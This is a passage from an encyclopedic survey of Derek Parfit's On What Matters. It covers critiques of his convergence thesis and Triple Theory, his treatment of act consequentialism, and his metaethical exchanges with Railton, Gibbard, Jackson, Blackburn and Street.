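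Parfit's answer is to try to derive rule consequentialism from a Kantian formula, using premises about reasons. A successful derivation would show a connection that shared intuitions alone don't explain. But he reached that formula by revising Kant's whenever it gave the wrong verdict, as it did about the egoist who saves a child and the racist hotel owner. So intuitions strongly shaped the formula he starts from.

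### Three theories or one

Baumann grants that the derivation works and asks how many theories we would then have. Parfit's image of the climbers suggests three theories with the same verdicts, while his formula suggests a single theory that combines them. Baumann argues that Parfit faces a problem either way.

If there are three theories, they agree about which acts are wrong but not about why. A rule consequentialist, a Kantian and a contractualist can all condemn a lying promise, but each thinks it is wrong because it fails their own theory's test. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, compares this to a problem in the philosophy of science, where two theories can fit all the same observations but make conflicting claims about what explains them. Standard examples include the Ptolemaic and Copernican accounts of how the planets move.

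If two theories account for the evidence equally well, we have no reason to believe one over the other. If they also conflict, they can't both be true. Baumann concludes that someone with Parfit's strict view of disagreement shouldn't consider either of them true. Convergence even makes the conflict harder to resolve. While Kantians and consequentialists disagreed about cases, they could hope that a new case would show who was right, but once they agree about every case, none can. We might still prefer one theory because it is simpler, but that would be choosing between the theories rather than reconciling them.

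Parfit could say that agreement about verdicts is enough. He claims only that in ideal conditions we wouldn't have deep and widespread moral disagreements, not that we would resolve every disagreement. Baumann replies that disagreements about why acts are wrong are among the deepest, and asks why we should trust our verdicts if we can't explain them.

The second part of this reply isn't convincing. Most of us are much surer that it is wrong to torture people for fun than we are of any explanation of why it is wrong. If one of the three theories is true, their shared verdicts are correct whichever one it is, so agreement about verdicts would be a gain. But the first part is hard to answer, because Parfit says much the same. Just before he introduces the mountain, he says that moral disagreements are deepest when they concern the nature of morality and moral reasoning, rather than the wrongness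 of particular acts. Agreement about verdicts leaves many of those disagreements unresolved.

If instead there is only the Triple Theory, we don't have to choose between explanations. But Parfit calls this theory "only one-third Consequentialist", because it is consequentialist about which principles we ought to follow and not about why we ought to follow them. Baumann concludes that it isn't consequentialist at all, since consequentialists, whatever else they disagree about, all explain right and wrong by appealing to outcomes. When a consequentialist and a Kantian agree about a few cases, neither partly adopts the other's theory, and he sees no reason why agreement about all cases should be different. At least two of the traditions would have to give up their central claim, so the Triple Theory doesn't seem to reconcile them. Commentators also disagree about which tradition it favours.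 Charles Larmore thinks the Kantian part is basic, Herman sees mostly consequentialism, and Scanlon thinks it favours contractualism.

Perhaps each tradition supplies part of the explanation. Baumann doubts that Parfit meant this, and he points out that the parts wouldn't fit together in any familiar way, because they don't cover different areas of morality and each picks out the whole set of principles on its own.

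T. Chappell suggests another way to reconcile moral theories: they may answer different questions. A utilitarian might be asking what it would be best to do, a Kantian which acts we have conclusive reason not to do, and a contractualist how we should justify our acts to one another. The theories would then neither conflict nor converge, and nobody would have to change their mind. But this doesn't reconcile the three theories as Parfit states them, because he presents each as an account of which acts are wrong.

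Parfit seems to lean towards the Kantian explanation, since he regards that part of the theory as more fundamental than the consequentialist part. He can reasonably tell consequentialists that they have the right principles for the wrong reason if his arguments are good enough, and Baumann accepts that careful opponents should change their views when they meet good arguments. But then Parfit is defending one explanation against others, as moral philosophers usually do, and he can't also count supporters of the others as people who already agree with him.

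### Whether agreement is evidence

Richard Yetter Chappell questions the argument's first premise, that disagreement among careful thinkers counts against moral truth. We can always imagine coherent moral outlooks very different from our own, and we may have no argument against them that doesn't assume something their defenders would deny. Chappell thinks that if such outlooks are a problem, they would be one even if nobody actually held them. But we are in the same position with someone who doubts that the world is more than five minutes old, and we don't give up our beliefs about the past. For Chappell, disagreement matters when it shows that we have made a mistake by our own standards, and meeting someone who starts from different moral assumptions doesn't show that.

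Agreement can be worth little. Michael Rosen observes that almost everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but that people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that it was justifiable. We think they were wrong, but our reason is not that we outnumber them.

But Chappell goes too far if he means that actual disagreement is never evidence. Parfit believes that we have an intuitive ability to recognise reasons. If a real thermometer that seems as well made as ours gives a different reading, we have reason to check, whereas merely imagining such a thermometer gives us none. Similarly, if people who seem good at recognising reasons keep reaching different conclusions, that is some evidence that the ability is less reliable than Parfit thinks. Agreement between them would be evidence that it is reliable, provided that they reached it independently. This is again a problem for Parfit's agreement,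 since he did most of the revising himself.

### Act consequentialism

Even if Parfit has reconciled his three theories, the agreement leaves out act consequentialists. They include Sidgwick, whom Parfit called his master, and Peter Singer, so they are hard to dismiss as less careful thinkers. Hooker notes that in *Reasons and Persons* Parfit himself appeared to think act consequentialism the best moral theory. By volume 1 of *On What Matters*, he was sharply criticising it for implying, for example, that a doctor should secretly kill one patient if the organs would save five others.

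Yet in the same volume Parfit says it is very plausible that "all that ultimately matters is how well things go". Anyone who believes this will wonder why we should follow the best rules when breaking one would make things go better. Parfit's Kantian argument for the rules doesn't rest on this belief, but that gives act consequentialists no reason to give up their theory. In correspondence with Singer in May 2011, the month the book came out, Parfit made clear that he had not rejected act consequentialism as indefensible, though readers generally thought he had.

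In volume 3, Parfit gives act consequentialism more space than any other moral theory and tries to bring it closer to the rest. He mainly proposes that acts can be good or bad in themselves. If breaking a promise is bad in itself, an act consequentialist can say that we ought to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit people slightly more. When breaking it would save many lives, the benefit outweighs the badness. Parfit calls this view Act-involving Act Consequentialism, and it gives many of the same verdicts as common-sense morality.

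Hooker objects, first, that if it is good in itself for parents to help their own children, this theory implies that we should promote such help wherever it occurs. Suppose that helping your children would leave several other parents unable to help theirs. The theory would then count against helping yours, but most of us think that you have a special duty to your own children that can outweigh this. Hooker also objects that the theory needs a long list of acts that are good or bad in themselves, whereas rule consequentialism and its partners in the Triple Theory can reach equally plausible verdicts from a single idea and so explain more.

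Parfit also tries to move common-sense morality towards act consequentialism. He argues that when an unintended threat such as a fire, a flood or a runaway train endangers people, we may do whatever would cause fewer of them to be killed. This would allow us to push one person in front of a train to save five, which most people think is wrong. Parfit says his principle doesn't cover a doctor who kills someone to transplant their organs, because that case involves no unintended threat, but he doesn't explain why organ failure isn't one.

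He also suggests that we could see impartial rationality, like egoism, as an external rival to morality. An egoist needn't say that selfish acts are morally right, only that we have most reason to do them. Someone could similarly say that we have most reason to do whatever is impartially best and leave questions of right and wrong to the Triple Theory. The two views would then not disagree about what is wrong, but they could still conflict about what to do. Most act consequentialists, however, intend their theory as an account of right and wrong.

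Parfit still prefers rule consequentialism. One argument, which Hooker strongly endorses, concerns acts such as polluting, where each person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. We can explain why these acts are wrong more easily by looking at what people do together than by looking for the harm in each act. Another argument starts from the claim that how well things go matters most. Parfit says things would go best if we had the best motives and tried to follow the best rules, so that is what we ought to do. If we all cared equally about everyone, for instance, we would lose the strong love for particular people that is one of the greatest goods in most lives.

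An act consequentialist can accept nearly all of this. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had argued that act consequentialism could be true even if things would go better if most people didn't believe it. Hooker adds that things might go best if some people were act consequentialists and others followed ordinary rules. Parfit sets this possibility aside, arguing that moral truths aren't true only for certain people, so everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs. Hooker finds this surprising, because Parfit had done so much to distinguish which moral beliefs are true from which ones people ought to have. The claim that everyone ought to share moral beliefs also fits badly with the Triple Theory, whose supporters can share a set of rules while holding different beliefs about what ultimately justifies them.

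## Moral truth and the attempted agreement with Railton and Gibbard

People who agree about which acts are wrong can still disagree about what it means to call an act wrong, and about whether such a claim can be true. In part 6, on metaethics, in volume 2, Parfit argued that most of the leading answers to these questions were deeply mistaken. He was more conciliatory in volume 3, where he argued that he had resolved his main disagreements with two opponents, the American philosophers Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard.

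### Irreducible truths and the charge of nihilism

Parfit himself is a non-naturalist. Natural facts are the kind we can confirm by observation, like those of physics or psychology. It is a natural fact that a burn would cause someone agony. Parfit thinks our reason to prevent the burn is a further fact, which no observation could establish. He calls such facts irreducibly normative because we can't restate them as facts about what people want or would want. He thinks we know them by thinking, as we know that a proof is valid.

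"Naturalism and Non-Cognitivism are both […] close to Nihilism", Parfit writes in volume 2. Naturalists believe that normative facts are natural facts, and non-cognitivists believe that moral judgements express attitudes and don't state facts. Few people who hold either view would say that nothing matters. But things can matter in the sense that we care about them, or in the sense that we have reasons to care about them. Nihilists deny only that things matter in the second sense, since people obviously do care about things. Parfit thinks that without irreducibly normative facts we would have no reason to care about anything, so nothing would matter in the second sense.

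Parfit had made a similar charge against his teacher R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist. *Normativity* (2006) discusses Hare's account of a friend whom a novel had persuaded that nothing matters. Hare told the friend that mattering isn't something that things do, and that when we say something matters, we are expressing our concern for it. Parfit thinks this concedes what the friend feared, because the only truth left is that we care.

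Parfit also argues that we ought to believe in irreducibly normative truths if there are any, and that if there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe. So accepting them could never go against what we ought to believe. This argument is ingenious, but it gives us no evidence that there are such truths, and someone who believed in them could still be mistaken.

### The triviality objection

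On the crudest form of naturalism, "right" simply means "maximises happiness". The utilitarian claim that it is right to maximise happiness would then be an empty tautology, and an egoist who denied it would only be misusing a word. Most naturalists avoid this by saying that "right" and "maximises happiness" differ in meaning but name the same property. Parfit's triviality objection is that the problem then returns:

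1. Suppose that being right and maximising happiness are the same property.
2. If it is true that acts which maximise happiness are right, this tells us something positive and important about those acts.
3. It could do so only by telling us that the acts have some further property, besides that of maximising happiness.
4. On the naturalist's view there is no further property.
5. So the naturalist can't explain how the claim is important.

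Parfit allows that the claim would still give us negative information, since we would then know to stop looking for a separate property of rightness. He later regretted the name of the objection, because learning that there were no irreducibly normative truths would hardly be trivial.

Naturalists reject the third step. Water and H₂O are the same substance, but discovering this was important. The naturalist David Copp says that "water is water" and "water is H₂O" state the same fact but are different truths, and that only the second is informative.

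In *Responses*, Parfit answers a similar argument that appeals to heat. To be hot, he says, is to have whatever property melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations. This description leaves open which property that is. Scientists found that it is the energy of moving molecules, and so learned how that energy is related to its effects. Someone might similarly discover that maximising happiness is the property that *makes* acts right. But the property that makes acts right is not the same as the property of *being* right, just as the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine but is not the same as the Moon's shining. A non-naturalist can therefore accept that maximising happiness makes acts right.

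Parfit also distinguishes two senses of "property". The phrases "the only even prime" and "the positive square root of 4" both apply to the number 2 and couldn't apply to anything else, so they name the same property in what he calls the necessarily co-extensional sense. But being the only even prime is not the same as being the positive square root of 4, so the phrases name two properties in a finer sense, which he calls the description-fitting sense in volume 3. If utilitarianism were true, "right" and "maximises happiness" would necessarily apply to the same acts, so they would name one property in the first sense, but Parfit claims they would still name two in the second.

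A naturalist can accept this too, since nobody denies that the descriptions differ. Parfit needs the second property to be more than another way of describing the first. A review of volume 3 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that he overlooks other explanations of why an identity can be informative. For example, we might learn something from a speaker's choice of words even though both expressions have the same content.

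Most of Parfit's critics reject the objection. Andrew Sepielli rejects it too in his review of Singer's collection *Does Anything Really Matter?*, but he wishes that someone in the collection had tried to make it more attractive. If we fear that a world of natural facts contains no value, it may not comfort us to hear that one of those facts is also called "right", since the name adds nothing to the world. This seems to be the worry behind Parfit's argument.

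### Truth without anything to make it true

Singer had taught a seminar on a draft of the book in 2010 and then invited replies, mostly from philosophers Parfit had criticised. Parfit had said that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, he and others would have wasted much of their lives. In the first essay, Larry Temkin asks whether Parfit's life has been wasted, and answers that many possibilities lie between the robust values Parfit wanted and no values at all. Values might depend on our minds, for instance, or hold only for some people. Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, complains that Parfit had to show that everyone who seemed to disagree with him either lacked the concepts to do so or didn't really accept their own view. Schroeder is a naturalist, but says he would give up naturalism if it turned out to imply that nothing really matters.

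Temkin also advised Parfit to look for what he could learn from rival views. Parfit says in volume 3 that he tried to do this, and that he had misunderstood Railton and Gibbard. He also put more weight on an idea from volume 2, and renamed his view Non-Realist Cognitivism to reflect it. The view is cognitivist because normative claims can be true, and non-realist because they aren't true by correctly describing some part of reality. Parfit contrasts it with an older non-naturalism that adds strange non-natural entities to the world. He thinks that truths about reasons, like those of arithmetic, don't depend on whether such entities as numbers exist in any weighty sense. On his view, saying that an act has the property of being wrong adds nothing to saying that it is wrong.

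Many philosophers find it unclear what this kind of truth is. Chappell raised the problem before the book came out, in a 2010 blog post, *Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism*. Etiquette has its own standards of correctness, and so would an "anti-morality" that reversed ours. Parfit thinks morality is really right in a way that these aren't, but it is hard to see what this could mean if nothing makes moral claims true. The problem remains even if talk of properties adds nothing to a claim. As the Notre Dame reviewer points out, "It has the property of being a black hole" means no more than "it is a black hole", but both are substantial claims about what exists.

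Farbod Akhlaghi, in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating* (2022), suggests a principled reason for Parfit to treat ethics like arithmetic. Some philosophers think that necessary truths don't need anything to make them true, and basic normative truths may be necessary. But this doesn't tell us which normative claims are true. "Suffering gives us a reason to prevent it" and "suffering gives us a reason to cause it" would each be necessary if true, and we still want to know what makes one true and the other false. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't settle this, since philosophers of mathematics disagree just as much about what makes arithmetic true.

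The new emphasis made it easier for Parfit to agree with naturalists. Copp supposes, for the sake of argument, that acts are wrong just when they undermine general welfare. "This act will undermine general welfare" and "this act is wrong" would then report the same fact about the world. But they would be different true propositions, and someone could believe the first without believing the second. Parfit takes the second proposition to state a non-natural normative fact, and concludes that he and Copp no longer deeply disagree. He says he had meant to call naturalism close to nihilism only when its defenders deny that such facts exist.

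This is a larger retreat than Parfit admits. Copp still thinks that when an act is wrong, there is no further fact beyond its effect on welfare. If a difference between two propositions is enough to avoid nihilism, few naturalists were ever close to being nihilists.

### Railton

Railton is the kind of naturalist that the triviality objection was meant to refute. He thinks that normative concepts can't be defined in natural terms, but that they refer to natural properties. Sepielli explains that Railton's essay for Singer's collection compares a concept to a job description. The job description for "heat" includes melting solids. The one for "most reason to do" includes a special role in deciding how to act, along with some clear cases that any candidate must fit. A naturalist can then make a real discovery by finding the natural property that does this job.

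Parfit thinks such a description of the job has to be normative. In his view, if we look for whatever makes acts right, we will find something other than rightness itself. Railton can answer that he has described the job by how the concept guides our decisions, which doesn't obviously presuppose any non-natural property. He also argues that value would be just as important if there were one property here rather than two.

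Railton then offers to accept irreducibly normative properties as "mere shadows of predicates", meaning that whenever we can call an act right, we can also speak of its property of being right. Since Parfit says that his normative properties have no ontological weight, Railton asks why these shadows aren't enough. In a reply that Parfit printed in volume 3, Railton says that he uses "job descriptions" much as Parfit uses description-fitting properties. He will count two properties where there are two descriptions, as long as nobody treats the second property as an extra thing in the world.

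Parfit says he can accept nearly everything Railton says in support of naturalism, but not naturalism itself. He wants Railton to distinguish rightness from the natural property that makes acts right. Railton prefers to say that "right" and some natural description present the same property in different ways, and he thinks that he and Parfit are speaking different dialects of a common language.

The Notre Dame reviewer thinks this attempted agreement doesn't quite resolve the original dispute about what moral words refer to, though it nearly lets Parfit and Railton endorse each other's sentences. They agree that we need normative concepts and that rightness isn't an extra ingredient of the world. But Railton had already accepted both claims, and Parfit had hinted at the second in volume 2. So they had disagreed less than Parfit believed, which is what he wanted to show. The agreement also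 leaves the triviality objection with little force, because if a further property can be merely another way of thinking about the same feature of an act, naturalists already had such a property.

### Gibbard

Gibbard is a quasi-realist expressivist. He starts by asking what someone is doing when she judges that she ought to act in some way, rather than what rightness is. His slogan is "Thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do". He argues that people who make such judgements can still properly call them true or false. Parfit objected that this view leaves no gap between judging and acting, though we often fail to do what we think we ought to do. Gibbard replies in Singer's collection that such judgements lead to action only in people whose plans control their motives. He also distinguishes disagreeing about what to do from merely doing different things.

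Gibbard had reviewed the first two volumes in the London Review of Books in 2012. He thought that Parfit succeeded "beautifully" in bringing Kant and Sidgwick together, but found his metaethics impossible to believe. Parfit says that we respond to reasons non-causally, and Gibbard asks how brains that evolved by natural selection could do this. He can see why evolution would make us good at geometry, because carpenters who get it wrong spoil their work. He finds it much harder to see how having beliefs that matched non-natural facts about reasons could have helped anyone. Parfit answered that evolution partly produced our ability to reason but later stopped governing it. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the ability came to track non-natural facts about reasons.

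Gibbard also had a reply to the charge of nihilism. If there are no non-natural properties, then either nothing matters or Parfit is wrong about what mattering is. We are far more certain that things matter than of any theory of mattering, so in that case we should conclude that Parfit is wrong. This seems decisive against using the fear of nihilism as an argument for non-naturalism, though a non-naturalist can still try to show that his account of mattering is correct.

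In volume 3, Parfit reports that he and Gibbard each now accept some version of the other's main claim. Gibbard accepts that there are irreducibly normative truths, and Parfit accepts that expressivists can at least partly explain much of our normative thinking. But Gibbard's reply, which Parfit also printed, is more guarded. Gibbard had come to read Parfit as not believing in a non-natural realm that explains anything, and was "happy with talk of what's 'non-natural' so read". He thinks Parfit means by a "fact" what Gibbard would call a true thought, and seems to mean by a description-fitting "property" the concept of a property. Gibbard also complains that Parfit's account doesn't settle when two such properties are the same.

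They still differ over what getting things right is. Parfit imagines two England supporters. One says that nothing good happened today, the other reminds him that England beat Spain, and the first replies, "That's true." Neither would think that a Spaniard who called the result bad was mistaken. But if we hear that people have been rescued from a shipwreck and call this good news, we do think that anyone who denied it would be mistaken. Parfit therefore proposes a view he calls Expressivist Cognitivism. On this view, when we say that some fact is a reason to act, we are telling people to weigh it in favour of acting, and also claiming that in saying this we are getting it right.

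Gibbard could accept the phrase "getting it right", but he would probably explain it as he explains other normative language, by the state of mind it expresses. Parfit wants the phrase to mean something more, but he has trouble saying what, because he has denied that anything in reality makes a normative judgement correct. The Notre Dame reviewer suspects that on Parfit's final view the difference between the natural and the normative lies only in how we think, and that reality is as Parfit's opponents had always said.

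Parfit's agreement with Gibbard seems substantial but incomplete. Both reject a mysterious realm of values, and both think we can reason seriously about how to live. But this leaves open whether a normative truth is anything more than a thought that we have good reason, by our own standards, to endorse, and Parfit had said that everything depended on that question.

### Those who didn't agree

Even if Parfit had fully agreed with Railton and Gibbard, many other able philosophers would still have opposed him. In Singer's collection, for example, Michael Smith defends a form of subjectivism, Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligations depend on what can motivate us, and Andrew Huddleston denies that Nietzsche's views were as close to Parfit's as Parfit had hoped.

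Frank Jackson, an Australian naturalist, argues that properties which necessarily belong to exactly the same things are one property. Since an act's natural features settle whether it is right, he thinks we can identify rightness with some natural property, perhaps a very complicated one. Parfit replies that being the only even prime and being the positive square root of 4 necessarily belong to the same number, but are two properties in his finer sense of the word. But this treats a dispute about what properties are as a misunderstanding about a word. Jackson also has an answer to the triviality objection. With Philip Pettit, he proposes that we take all the claims of mature common-sense morality about rightness, fairness and so on, and replace the moral words with blanks. What remains describes a network of roles in non-moral terms, and rightness is whatever natural property fills its role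 in that network. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Parfit may have underestimated this answer because he believed that nobody took naturalism about the meanings of moral words seriously.

Simon Blackburn, the other leading quasi-realist, refused Parfit's terms altogether. Parfit had objected that quasi-realists can't explain what it is for an attitude to be mistaken. If they say a mistaken attitude is one we would give up from a better standpoint, they have to explain "better", which seems to require the idea of a mistake. Blackburn replies with a parody in which someone makes the same objection to a philosopher called Bramsey, who thinks judgements of probability express our willingness to bet. Blackburn thinks this objection plainly fails, because Bramsey can say that one bookmaker responds to evidence better than another. In a passage quoted in a comment on Chappell's post *Expressivism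 and Evidence* (2010), Blackburn adds that Parfit himself only restates moral claims in other terms, as when he says that an act is wrong if there are decisive reasons against it.

Chappell finds the objection to Bramsey more convincing than Blackburn seems to have intended. Suppose two bookmakers learn that a horse has a broken leg. One lowers his estimate of its chances, and the other, who has bizarre assumptions about evidence, raises his. Blackburn can call the first more sensitive to evidence, but Chappell thinks that, as an expressivist, he can only be voicing his own standards. This is a fair complaint, but Blackburn's is fair too, since Parfit thinks that we can't helpfully define the concept of a reason and so can hardly offer much more than a restatement himself. Parfit has a better reply to another of Blackburn's objections, that no reasons move everyone. He says that it can matter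 greatly that someone acts wrongly, even if the fact that the act is wrong has no effect on that person.

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that what we have reason to do depends on our own evaluative attitudes. Evolution strongly influenced those attitudes, favouring ones that helped our ancestors to reproduce. She argues that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, evolution could have led us to them only by an extraordinary coincidence. Parfit answers that her argument undermines itself, because our beliefs about evidence evolved too. He also says that natural selection can't explain all our moral beliefs. Believing that everyone's well-being matters equally, for instance, would hardly have helped anyone to reproduce.

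The first answer is weak, because accurate beliefs about the world often help people survive. The second is better, but evolution might have produced the belief indirectly, by making us care about our own suffering and giving us a general tendency to look for consistency. Street also objects that Parfit relies on moral beliefs to defend the reliability of moral beliefs. In his essay for the collection, Chappell advises Parfit to reject the demand for any other kind of defence. Sepielli is less sure, since we can explain why our senses are reliable about ordinary objects and would be troubled if we couldn't. Such an explanation is harder to find for Parfit's normative truths, because he says they don't cause anything.
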